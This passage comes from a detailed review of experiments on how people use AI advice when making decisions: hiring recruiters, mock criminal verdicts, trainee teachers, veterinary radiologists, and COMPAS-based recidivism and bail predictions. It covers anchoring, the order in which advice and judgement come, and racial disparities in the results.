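Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment, that the recruiters overrode good advice too often rather than deferring too much. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything it recommended, but their accuracy was about 74%. Even the recruiters whose tool was always right, and who had read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases, departed from it on about 15% of applications. The online workers who identified occupations from biographies also overrode good advice too often,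 and they too gained little by it.

The 53% in the table is puzzling. Two people who judged independently, one right 72% of the time and the other 75%, would agree on about 61% of applications. Recruiters with the tool that was 75% accurate apparently agreed with it less often than that, yet made slightly more correct decisions than recruiters without AI. To do that, they would have needed to be remarkably good at spotting its mistakes.

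Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions, and the wording might have changed how people worked. Recruiters with the better tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the worse one read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The practice round did little to show recruiters the real difference, since over eight applications the better tool would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the worse one 2. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time, which seems about right given the p-values. He also says the preregistration highlighted the confidence measure, whereas Dell'Acqua says he preregistered both. The preregistration was under embargo, so Collins could not check.

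Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the worse tool to experienced recruiters. They gained more from it than inexperienced ones, but he reports no test of whether the two groups differed, and the margins of error are wide.

### How a better tool could lower attention

Dell'Acqua's theory of why attention might drop is based on effort, not anchoring. In his model, a recruiter can either follow the AI's signal or examine the application herself, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort, valued at C. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so examining the application is worth 1 − C. She examines it only when the AI leaves her in enough doubt, meaning that the probability that the applicant is good lies between C and 1 − C.

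The signal, s, is a number from 0 to 1 that tends to be higher for good applicants. A second number, a, describes the tool's precision, and at a = 1 the signal is worthless. If a share p of all applicants are good, then by Bayes' rule:

probability of a good applicant = s^(a−1) × p / [s^(a−1) × p + (1 − s)^(a−1) × (1 − p)]

Suppose half the applicants are good, examining an application reduces the recruiter's payoff by 0.2, and the signal for one applicant is 0.7. With a tool of precision 2, the probability that the applicant is good is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70. Going by the AI is worth 0.70 and examining the application is worth 0.80, so the recruiter examines it and gets the right answer. Now the employer buys a more precise tool, with precision 4. The same signal gives a probability of 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93. Going by the AI is now worth more than examining the application,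 so she stops examining applications like this one, and her accuracy on them drops from 100% to about 93%.

The recruiter's judgement is undistorted in that she gives the score exactly the weight it deserves and decides that reducing the remaining risk isn't worth her time. She saves effort, but her mistakes harm the employer and the applicants. If this is what happens in practice, showing her the score later would help only if the procedure forced her to examine the file first. Paying her more for accuracy might also work, and Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives as one possible remedy.

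The model's weak point is its assumption that effort always reveals the truth. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, well below the tool's 85%. When a recruiter stops checking a tool more accurate than she is, the employer may lose very little. Dell'Acqua calls this assumption of perfect accuracy a simplification and argues that the basic tension would remain without it. That is true as long as the recruiter can find something in the file that the tool has missed.

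### Do recruiters trust machines more than people?

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested whether practitioners defer more to an algorithm than to a human adviser. The 694 participants, all French professionals involved in hiring, each read a job description for an HR manager and two résumés, one that matched the job exactly and one that was clearly less suitable. Some then got a recommendation from an algorithm, others got one from the head of a recruitment agency, and a control group got none. Half of the recommendations favoured the more suitable applicant and half the less suitable one. Everyone then scored both résumés out of ten and ranked them.

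Participants said they trusted the human expert more, by a little under half a point on a nine-point scale. Their choices told a different story:

| Recommendation | Ranked the unsuitable résumé first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong, from the human expert | 40.0% |
| Wrong, from the algorithm | 55.4% |

When the algorithm recommended the worse résumé, a small majority of participants ranked it first, whereas a clear majority of the control group preferred the better one. Correct recommendations had a much smaller effect. The published percentages imply that just under 70% ranked the better résumé first when the algorithm favoured it, compared with 64% of the control group. Participants trusted the algorithm almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They apparently had trouble telling good advice from bad, which makes automation bias dangerous.

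Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are careful about calling it that. More than a third of the control group preferred the unsuitable résumé without any prompting, and the group's average scores for the two résumés were only about half a point apart. When a choice is this close, a modest nudge can change many rankings. Participants may also have reasoned that the algorithm had detected something they had missed. It would be sensible to believe this about an unfamiliar tool, and 63% of them had never used one.

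The evidence for a difference between the algorithm and the human expert is weaker than the percentages suggest. Scores differed between right and wrong advice by 0.83 points for the algorithm and 0.44 for the expert, but the gap between these two effects was not significant. The expert's advice also came as excerpts from a phone conversation, whereas the algorithm ranked the applicants by how well they matched the job. A ranking may simply be easier to copy than a conversation, regardless of who or what produces it.

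Participants with more recruiting experience were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong algorithm (p = 0.053). Dell'Acqua, by contrast, describes experienced recruiters as more inclined to think for themselves. An employer can't safely assume that seniority will either protect against bad advice or make the problem worse.

### The case for anchoring on a valid score

Many psychologists who study personnel selection doubt that a recruiter's own judgement is better than the score that might pull them away from it. *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias* (Shu, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota, starts its argument from decades of research on two ways of combining information about a person. An expert can weigh test results, interviews and references in their head, or a formula can combine them by a fixed rule. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such comparisons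 in 1954 and found that the formula did at least as well every time. Shu also cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues on hiring and academic admissions, in which formulas predicted most outcomes better than experts did and the rest equally well.

People do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter may give work experience more weight in the morning than after lunch, while a formula always gives it the same weight. People also give too much weight to whatever stands out. They sometimes know something decisive that the formula lacks, but this is rare, and experts tend to think it happens more often than it does.

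However, employers rarely let a formula decide, and Shu takes this as given. If recruiters are going to rely on their own judgement, and anchoring is so hard to prevent, it may make sense to give them a good anchor. The anchored recruiter only has to do better than she would have done without the anchor, not beat the formula.

A little arithmetic shows when this should work. Suppose a recruiter's ratings typically miss an applicant's later performance by 20 points and the score typically misses by 10. Suppose too that the errors are independent and that neither rater leans too high or too low on average. If she moves a share w of the way from her own rating to the score, her typical error becomes:

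√[(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²]

The error is 20 at w = 0, about 11 at w = 0.5, and lowest, at about 9, when w = 0.8. If she anchors so heavily that she copies the score outright (w = 1), she gives it too much weight but still halves her original error to 10. With a poor tool that typically misses by 30 points, moving halfway to the score still lowers her error slightly, to 18, but copying it raises her error to 30. Anchoring is therefore a much smaller danger with a good tool than with a bad one. The calculation does not cover a tool that marks down one race, like the one in the American experiment, because those errors do not average out for people of that race.

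Shu tested the idea by giving some participants a prediction for each hiring judgement and comparing them with participants who received none. The predictions came from a simple formula that gave every piece of information equal weight. Participants read that the predictions came from a statistical formula, an expert, or a combination of the two. Shu also varied how precise the predictions were. The analysis of these features covers 1,045 people.

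Participants who saw the predictions made more consistent and more accurate judgements. More precise predictions influenced them more, but the supposed source made no difference to how closely they followed the predictions. This differs from the French result, where the algorithm seemed to have more influence than the human expert, and it adds to the suspicion that the form of the advice mattered there. But when the prediction was precise, people who thought it came from an expert made less accurate judgements than people who thought it came from a formula.

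Following the prediction more closely did not reliably make people more accurate, because the equal-weights formula was not the best one and some participants found better weights. In an exploratory analysis, strong anchoring helped only the participants who had not found better weights. The others were more accurate when they stayed further from the prediction. People with more experience of selecting employees anchored less.

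Shu's comparison of people with and without predictions can't distinguish anchoring from sensible use of the information. It supports showing recruiters a valid score, but not necessarily showing it first, since recruiters who form their own judgement first get the same information a few minutes later.

It is harder to tell whether the scores on sale are valid. Most of the evidence for formulas comes from combining known predictors, such as test results and interview ratings, by a fixed rule. Langer and colleagues warn that these older findings may not apply to software that scores a recorded interview or a motivational letter. They cite two studies in which automatic ratings correlated with human ones at about 0.6 to 0.7. The software can therefore imitate human raters, but the argument for formulas is that human judgement is unreliable. The correlations do not show that the people the software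 rates highly turn out to be good at the job.

### Anchoring on the previous applicant

A recruiter who never sees a score can still anchor on her own recent decisions. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley studied this in 2022 using college admissions, where officers read applications one after another. An applicant who deserves 70 might get 75 if the officer has just rated two excellent applicants 90, but 65 if the previous two were weak.

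Recruiters who judge an application before seeing the AI's output can still be anchored by the previous application. To detect this, researchers need to compare ratings of the same application when it follows strong and weak ones, ideally in random order. Langer and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having people choose among six applicants at once, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters decided on 44 in a row.

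A ranking tool can combine the two kinds of anchor. If the software sorts the applicants from best to worst and the recruiter reads them in that order, she judges each person straight after others whom the tool scored at least as highly. To remove both anchors, the employer would have to shuffle the files as well as hide the scores, because the ranked order would still determine which decisions she had just made.

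## Mock verdicts with the AI's opinion given before or after

The students who chose sales managers got a ranking that was never wrong, so their results couldn't show whether seeing it early does harm. Agudo and colleagues compared the same two orders in mock criminal cases, using a supposed AI that was wrong a third of the time. People who judged a defendant before seeing a wrong estimate were right far more often than people who judged after seeing it. But they lost most of that advantage once they saw the estimate and made their final decision, which is the one that affects the defendant.

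### What participants saw and did

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform. Few had any background in law. Each participant judged three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of making threats and one of trespassing. Each case began with a short description and seven witness testimonies, which either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. Other people had rated the testimonies in advance, five of the seven as clear and two as somewhat ambiguous.

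The 76 people in the AI-first group then saw the AI's estimate of the probability of guilt, which was either "high" or "low". Two buttons below it let them confirm or modify the estimate, as in RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Anyone who clicked "modify" picked high, medium or low from a list. On the next screen, which didn't show the AI's estimate, participants closed the case by giving their own judgement on the same three-point scale.

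The 74 people in the judgement-first group gave their own judgement straight after the testimonies, then saw the AI's estimate and confirmed or changed their judgement.

The researchers set the AI's estimates in advance instead of running an AI during the experiment. The estimates matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants weren't told how often the AI was right. An answer was correct if it matched the testimonies, so "medium" always counted as wrong.

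### A first judgement that did not last

The table gives the percentage of each group that answered correctly.

| | AI-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI: own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Wrong AI: after confirming or modifying its estimate | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Right AI: own judgement correct in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

The gap between 36.8% and 66.2% is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. However, only the AI-first group had seen the wrong estimate when they gave these judgements, so the gap measures the AI's total influence, not the effect of the order. The same is true of the two cases where the AI was right.

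The effect of the order can be measured only after both groups have seen the estimate. By then, the number of correct answers in the judgement-first group had fallen from 49 to 32, so at least 17 people had abandoned a correct judgement. The judgement-first group's accuracy of 43.2% was not significantly better than the AI-first group's 34.2% (p = 0.26). Agudo and colleagues chose this comparison because in real offices the procedure ends when the official confirms or modifies the estimate. The gap is smaller when each group's last answers are compared, at 43.2% and 36.8%.

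With groups this small, the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit from judging first. An AI can't affect a judgement that someone states before seeing its output, but judging first protects the final decision only if the person sticks to a correct judgement after seeing a wrong estimate, and many of these participants did not.

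*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites the experiments as evidence that wrong suggestions cause mistakes people would have avoided on their own. The fall from 49 to 32 supports that reading.

### Shaken without complying

Very few people simply adopted the wrong estimate. Subtracting the correct answers and the agreements from each group's total leaves the people who answered "medium":

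| Answer with the wrong AI on screen | AI-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | 32 |
| Medium | 35 | 32 |
| Same as the AI | 15 | 10 |

Of the 150 participants, 25 agreed with the AI's wrong estimate and 125 overrode it, but 67 of those 125 gave another wrong answer. An auditor who counted overrides might therefore overestimate how well human oversight was working.

A person can answer "medium" without thinking that the AI is right. A participant who reads seven testimonies of guilt might put the chance that the defendant is guilty at 85%, or odds of about 5.7 to 1, and call that "high". An AI then estimates a low probability of guilt, and she believes the AI is right two times in three. Such an AI is twice as likely to give a low estimate for an innocent defendant as for a guilty one. If its mistakes are unrelated to the testimonies, she should halve her odds to about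 2.8 to 1, or 74%. If she reserves "high" for 75% and above, her answer is now "medium".

She still thinks the defendant is probably guilty and has given the AI's opinion the weight it deserves, but the researchers would count her answer as an error. Some of the 67 people may have reasoned this way. Others may have been unsure and picked the middle option as a compromise. The experiment can't distinguish between the two groups because nobody reported a probability.

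The reason a risk rating changed may not matter much to a real defendant. If a risk category determines how closely the authorities supervise someone, moving from low to medium has consequences even when the official never agreed that the risk was high.

People who check an algorithm can also fail by correcting it too little. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants monitored an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance, expressed as percentiles. They would also look diligent to someone who only counted interventions, but they adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of those with small errors. When they did adjust an estimate, they changed the badly wrong ones by less, an average of 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for those with small errors.

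### Nine cases and a finer scale

Agudo and colleagues preregistered a second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico or Spain. The AI-first group had 132 people and the judgement-first group had 128. Each person judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three, one for each type of crime. The AI was always right in the first case, so that people would start with some confidence in it. The researchers wrote six new cases with ChatGPT's help and dropped the ambiguous testimonies, leaving five clear ones per case. They wanted to know whether a wrong AI could mislead people even when the right answer was obvious.

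Participants now gave their own judgement of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages:

| | AI-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI, testimonies of innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| Wrong AI, testimonies of guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| Right AI, testimonies of innocence | 16.9 | 18.9 |
| Right AI, testimonies of guilt | 81.3 | 77.8 |

A wrong estimate moved people's judgements nine or ten points in the wrong direction, and both differences were significant. On average, though, people who saw it still leaned clearly towards the verdict the testimonies supported.

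When the AI was right, seeing its opinion first moved judgements two to three and a half points in the right direction. Neither difference was significant by itself, and Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct support helps less than one might think. The effect was indeed small, but their analysis gives some evidence that it was real, since the AI-first group's judgements across both kinds of testimony were significantly further towards the correct end of the scale (p = 0.022).

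As in the first experiment, only the AI-first group had seen the AI's estimate, so these differences don't show that anyone gave it too much weight. By the same calculation as for the participant at 85%, someone who starts at the average of 18.1 and learns that an AI with two-thirds accuracy disagrees should move to about 31, and someone who starts at the average of 79.8 should move to about 66. Participants who saw the wrong estimate averaged 28.2 and 70.8, so they moved slightly less. The comparison is rough, since it treats an average as if it were one person and participants didn't know the AI's accuracy. Participants also had good reason to distrust an AI that contradicted five clear testimonies. Even so, the size of the shift isn't evidence that the AI influenced them too much.

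In the second experiment, judging first again gave no detectable protection against wrong final decisions. When people confirmed or modified the three wrong estimates, 31.3% of the judgement-first group got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the AI-first group (p = 0.77). These percentages are low partly because all three answers had to be right, and someone who is right about two-thirds of the time has only a 30% chance of being right three times in a row. Outright agreement with the AI was again uncommon, with 21.1% of the judgement-first group and 24.2% of the AI-first group agreeing with at least one wrong estimate.

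The second experiment is weaker evidence that people abandoned correct judgements. Participants gave their own judgement on a 0–100 scale, but could still choose only high, medium or low when they modified the AI's estimate. Someone who first answered 65 and then chose "medium" may not have changed her mind. The first experiment used the same scale for both answers, so this problem doesn't affect the fall from 66.2% to 43.2%.

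### Trainee teachers who kept their advantage

In another experiment, judging first did protect the final decision. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 descriptions of classroom situations. For each, they picked one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was correct only if both matched the choice of an expert panel. Half of the AI's recommendations matched the panel's choice and half contained a plausible mistake. Yan analysed 72 people who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation and 76 who saw the recommendation first.

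When the AI was wrong, 53.5% of the judgement-first group's final answers were correct, compared with 37.3% of the AI-first group's. The judgement-first group also copied the wrong recommendation in full less often (25.8% against 46.8%). They still used the AI's advice. Correct recommendations turned a wrong answer into a right one 19.5% of the time, while wrong recommendations turned a right answer into a wrong one 10.3% of the time.

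It isn't clear why these first judgements held up better than the mock verdicts. One possible reason is that Agudo and colleagues' last screen asked people to confirm or modify the AI's estimate, which made the AI's answer the starting point again, even for those who had just given their own. Yan asked instead for a final plan and reason. Another possible reason is that the teachers had no "medium" option to fall back on. Nobody has tested either explanation.

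Yan's evidence also has weaknesses. The analysis was not preregistered, and the same experts reviewed both the answer key and the recommendations. Only the AI-first group received a prompt to reread the situation before giving their final answers, though this should have helped that group if the prompt made any difference.

### When the AI-first order gives better decisions

Seeing the AI early can help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong, so the better order depends partly on how often it is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy. The gain is how many more final decisions are correct under the AI-first order when the AI is right, in percentage points. The loss is how many fewer are correct when the AI is wrong. The AI-first order gives more correct decisions overall if:

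a × gain > (1 − a) × loss

If the gain and the loss are both positive, the two orders do equally well when the accuracy a equals loss / (gain + loss). Above that accuracy, giving the AI's opinion first is better.

Applying the rule requires final decisions for single cases, in both orders, with the AI right and with it wrong. Agudo and colleagues don't report final decisions for the cases where the AI was right. The 63.2% and 35.1% can't be used instead, because the judgement-first group gave those answers before seeing the AI's opinion. Both figures also count only people who got both cases right. A group where 35.1% did so could have an accuracy per case anywhere from 35%, if everyone else got both wrong, to 68%, if everyone else got one right.

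If the nine-point loss in the first experiment is accurate and the AI is right two times in three, the AI-first order would have to gain more than 4.5 points on cases where the AI is right to be better overall. The published figures don't show whether it did.

Yan reports all four figures, and so does *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven worked AI-first and eight worked judgement-first. The figures below cover the findings on which radiologists tend to agree, where the right answer is most reliable.

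| Correct final decisions | AI right, AI-first | AI right, judgement-first | AI wrong, AI-first | AI wrong, judgement-first | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 66.2% | 65.2% | 37.3% | 53.5% | 94% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% | 67% |

For the teachers, seeing the AI's opinion first gains 1 point when the AI is right and loses 16.2 when it is wrong, so the AI would have to be right 94% of the time before showing its opinion first would help. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, judging first would produce about 1.6 more correct answers per hundred. For the radiologists, the gain is 2 points and the loss 4, so the AI would have to be right only 67% of the time. Their AI was right on 94% of all findings, so showing its opinion first would produce about 1.6 more correct decisions per hundred.

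Neither break-even figure is precise. Yan's one-point gain was not statistically significant. After adjusting for how well people did before the experiment, the gain looks more like 4.5 points, which would lower the break-even accuracy to about 78%. If the true gain is zero, judging first is better at any accuracy below 100%. The radiologists' figures come from very few people, and the differences between the orders are within the margin of error. Accuracy is also a crude measure for them, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and someone who reported every dog as healthy would be right 93% of the time.

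The rule also treats every mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept for criminal cases. A court that thinks detaining a harmless defendant is worse than releasing a dangerous one would have to weight those errors differently.

An AI's accuracy can also differ between groups. Suppose a hiring tool judges 90% of applicants correctly, but only 60% of those with foreign certificates. If the break-even accuracy were 67%, as it was for the radiologists, giving the AI's opinion first would be better for applicants as a whole but worse for the payroll manager.

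When an AI rarely makes mistakes, the timing of its advice may make little difference to overall accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people decide whether two photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In their first experiment, people saw the AI's answer either immediately or only if they asked for it. Immediate advice helped significantly when it was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly but not significantly better if they had to ask. Overall performance was about the same either way. The experiment doesn't quite test the effect of judging first, because nobody had to commit to an answer before asking, and people asked in only about a quarter of cases.

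### First judgements that hardly move

The radiologists provide better evidence of anchoring than the mock verdicts. Their AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and added a red triangle if the figure was 60% or higher. The triangle added no information, yet at the 60% mark the AI-first group's chance of reporting a finding jumped by about 24 percentage points, compared with 11 in the judgement-first group, a significant difference. The triangle had less influence on findings that were dangerous for the animal, perhaps because the radiologists looked at those more carefully.

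Radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing what the AI showed them. When they had disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5% of their answers, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They therefore adopted few of the AI's mistakes, but also few of its corrections.

Agudo and colleagues recommend that people judge first and use the AI as a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. Referral to that person or committee would have to be automatic, because among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI, those who had judged first were less likely to say they would ask a colleague.

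## Forecasts of reoffending with and without a risk score

Anyone who read the testimonies in the mock criminal cases could work out the right answer, but a judge deciding on bail has to forecast what a defendant will do, which no one can know for certain from the file. Researchers study such forecasts by showing members of the public short profiles of real defendants and checking their predictions against court and police records. A risk score changed people's predictions a lot in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others, partly because the researchers measured its influence differently.

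### COMPAS and the prediction task

Several of the experiments use defendants from Broward County, Florida, where judges see scores from a tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Many state courts use similar tools for bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS scores run up to 10, and a higher score means a higher risk of reoffending. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, publishes little about how the tool works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest the score is a simple weighted sum of facts about the defendant.

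ProPublica, a US news organisation, compiled the COMPAS scores and later criminal records of 7,214 Broward defendants. The scores were right for roughly 65% of them, but wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of White defendants.

A profile typically gives the defendant's age, sex, current charge and number of earlier convictions. Participants predict whether the defendant will commit another crime within two years, or estimate how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Records are an imperfect check on these predictions because many crimes go unreported.

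According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), Dressel and Farid asked online workers to predict reoffending and concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than the workers. The workers were correct about 62% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this figure overstates the workers' ability, because they were told after each prediction whether it was correct, and judges rarely get that feedback.

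### Altered COMPAS scores

Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, used COMPAS to study how a risk score affects people's predictions. In the first experiment, online workers predicted whether 40 Broward defendants would reoffend. The 75 workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time, and the 75 who also saw the real COMPAS scores were right 51.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. (A third group saw the scores with a written warning.) COMPAS was correct for 65% of these defendants, so people would have done much better by copying it.

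In the second experiment, one group saw COMPAS scores that had been lowered by three points for each defendant, and another saw scores that had been raised by three, within the limits of 0 and 10. Participants then gave each defendant a risk score of their own. Those scores averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, a large and significant difference for the same 40 defendants. The first average is 35% lower than the second. The published figure of 42.3% is the difference divided by the midpoint of the two averages.

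The reported anchoring index of 0.57 is hard to reconcile with those averages. They differ by 2.08 points between the groups, which gives an index of 0.35 if the scores the groups saw were always six points apart. The altered scores were closer together near the ends of the scale, which raises the index. But an index of 0.57 would require an average gap of about 3.7 points between the scores, and only a defendant with a score of 10 would have had a gap smaller than four. Even an index of 0.35 is about as strong as the anchoring effect in the wheel of fortune experiment.

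Unlike the wheel, the altered scores looked informative. Participants believed the scores came from software that courts use, and had no way of telling they had been changed. They also had to answer on an unfamiliar scale, and the score in front of them was their only example of what a "6" looked like. Some may have changed their number without changing their view of the defendant, as the scale distortion theory of anchoring predicts. The results cover only the risk scores, so they don't show whether altered scores also changed people's yes-or-no predictions.

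### People who predicted first

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had participants judge first and found a much weaker effect. They asked 103 people in the United States, most of whom said they had served on a jury, whether each of 50 Broward defendants would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, read that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again with their first answer still visible. The researchers trained their own program on ProPublica's data because it isn't clear exactly what a COMPAS score predicts.

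Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. The initial 60.2% is close to Dressel and Farid's 62%, even though these participants received no feedback on their performance, so feedback may not explain the earlier result.

The 7.6% understates the program's influence. Participants already agreed with the program on 3,692 answers and disagreed on 1,458. They switched to its answer in 340 of those disagreements, or 23%. The published figures imply that the program was right in about 64% of the disagreements, so participants would have been more accurate if they had switched every time. They knew the program's accuracy but not their own, and may have overrated themselves.

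Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that the advice had more effect when the program predicted no new crime, which in court would favour release, but their counts can be read differently. When the program predicted a new crime, its advice cut the number of disagreements from 309 to 229, or 26%. When it predicted none, disagreements fell from 1,149 to 939, or 18%. So people who disagreed with the program were, if anything, more willing to follow advice that favoured detention. More answers moved towards release because participants had initially expected far more reoffending than the program did. They had expected it in 48% of their answers, and 24 of the 50 defendants did reoffend.

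The researchers then tested ways to make people use the advice more, with 20 participants in each group. Neither telling participants the outcome after every case nor paying them for correct predictions had a detectable effect. Paying them for agreeing with the program roughly doubled the share of answers they changed, to between 14% and 16%. The groups were too small to rule out modest effects of the other measures, since the estimates for the bonuses have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

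### Green and Chen's comparison of the two orders

Ben Green and Yiling Chen built a risk tool of their own from the records of 47,141 felony defendants across the United States. Participants estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The researchers marked each prediction with a Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

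In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online workers each judged 25 defendants. Those who saw only the profiles scored 0.756 on average, those who also saw the tool's risk score averaged 0.786, and the tool alone scored 0.807. Because both groups judged the same defendants, the researchers could calculate the risk score's influence much like weight of advice, using the first group's average in place of a first estimate. The result was 0.61. If people without the risk score put a defendant's risk at 50% and the tool put it at 30%, people who saw the risk score would typically say about 38%. They would have scored higher by adopting the tool's estimate outright, so its influence was not excessive.

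Green and Chen then compared six procedures in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants, with 40 cases per person. The table gives the average Brier scores relevant to the order.

| Procedure | Defendants | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgement-first, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
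| Judgement-first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| AI-first, with the outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Of the two remaining procedures, one filled in the tool's score as the default answer and the other showed which facts had raised or lowered it. Neither differed significantly from the plain AI-first order.

Final predictions about both defendants (p = 0.041) and loan applicants (p = 0.019) were better in the judgement-first order than in the AI-first order. With several comparisons, either p-value alone would be weak evidence, but the same pattern in two settings is more convincing.

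The benefit was very small, however. About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested, so answering 30% every time without looking at the profiles would have scored about 0.78, the same as the best result people achieved with the tool's help.

It is also doubtful that judging first worked by preventing anchoring, because across the procedures, groups that matched the tool's score more often made better predictions. Green and Chen suggest that judging first trained people, who apparently learned from the tool's scores for earlier defendants. The predictions this group made before seeing each defendant's score were better than those of people who never saw scores, although both groups had only the defendant's profile to use.

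Revealing the outcomes made predictions worse. After seeing whether the first defendant got into trouble, many people switched to predictions near 0% or 100%, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong. This may explain why feedback worsened these predictions but had no visible effect on people who could only answer yes or no.

### Racial differences in the use of scores

In the 554-person experiment, scores higher than people's unaided predictions had more influence when the defendant was Black (0.68) than when he was White (0.54). Lower scores had about the same influence for both. Higher scores raised predictions by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for White defendants, a modest difference in practice.

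Participants also went above the tool's score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of White defendants, and below it for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of White defendants. These departures were no longer significantly related to race once Green and Chen accounted for age, charge and criminal record. Participants seem to have raised their predictions for defendants with many earlier convictions, which the tool had already counted. Since the Black defendants had more convictions on average, counting those convictions twice widened the racial gap, even if no participant considered race.

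Green and Chen found the smallest racial differences in the judgement-first order. The gap in the influence of higher scores was 0.38 in the AI-first order and 0.07 in the judgement-first order, but these figures are not fully comparable. They measured influence in the AI-first group from the average prediction of people who saw only profiles, but in the judgement-first group from each person's own first prediction, which left out any racial bias already present in that prediction. The distance between final predictions and the tool's scores is a fairer test because they measured it the same way in both orders. The racial gap in that distance was 2.3 percentage points in the AI-first order and 0.6 in the judgement-first order, which still favours judging first.

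### How much the risk matters

A score can change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Courts also have to consider a defendant's liberty, family and ability to prepare a defence, and a report devoted to risk may lead them to give those things less weight. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, with 2,140 online participants who made decisions about defendants and loan applicants, as in the earlier work.

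Some participants estimated risks, while others decided whether to detain a defendant or refuse a loan. In each group, some saw the tool's score and some did not. The researchers kept the two tasks apart because asking people to estimate the risk before deciding would itself have drawn their attention to it. They took the average estimate for each defendant as the risk that the deciders perceived, and then modelled the chance of detention:

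log-odds without a score = −2.74 + 0.60 × r

log-odds with a score = −3.88 + 0.87 × r

Here r is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so a risk of 30% gives r = 3. Showing a score made detention decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention from about 28% to 22% at a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it from about 70% to 79% at a perceived risk of 60%.

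Anchoring acts earlier, on the judge's estimate of risk. A judge who would have put the risk at 40% might say 50% after seeing a high score, and detain the defendant for that reason. In Green and Chen's model, by contrast, two judges both put the risk at 60%, but the one who has seen a score is more likely to detain. Having judges write down their own estimate first wouldn't prevent this difference, and might increase it by focusing them on risk. A more accurate score wouldn't prevent it either, because data can't settle how much risk is worth accepting to keep a defendant free.

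People who saw risk scores detained 42.1% of defendants, compared with 44.5% for people who didn't, but White defendants benefited more. In simulations that isolated the change in how people weighed risk, that change widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points. In loan decisions, the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the refusal rate stayed at about 22% to 23%. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk.

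That conclusion assumes that the deciders perceived the same risks as the people who gave estimates. The estimators had to write a percentage just after the tool had shown them one, so they may have copied it more readily than the deciders believed it. If so, the deciders still thought the applicants were fairly risky and had not become more cautious. For defendants, the score may also have made people agree more about who is risky. The average estimate would then be a better guide to what each decider thinks, and decisions would appear to depend more steeply on risk. Green and Chen rule out greater confidence in the estimates as an explanation, but that does not rule out greater agreement between people.

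### Why the effects differ so much

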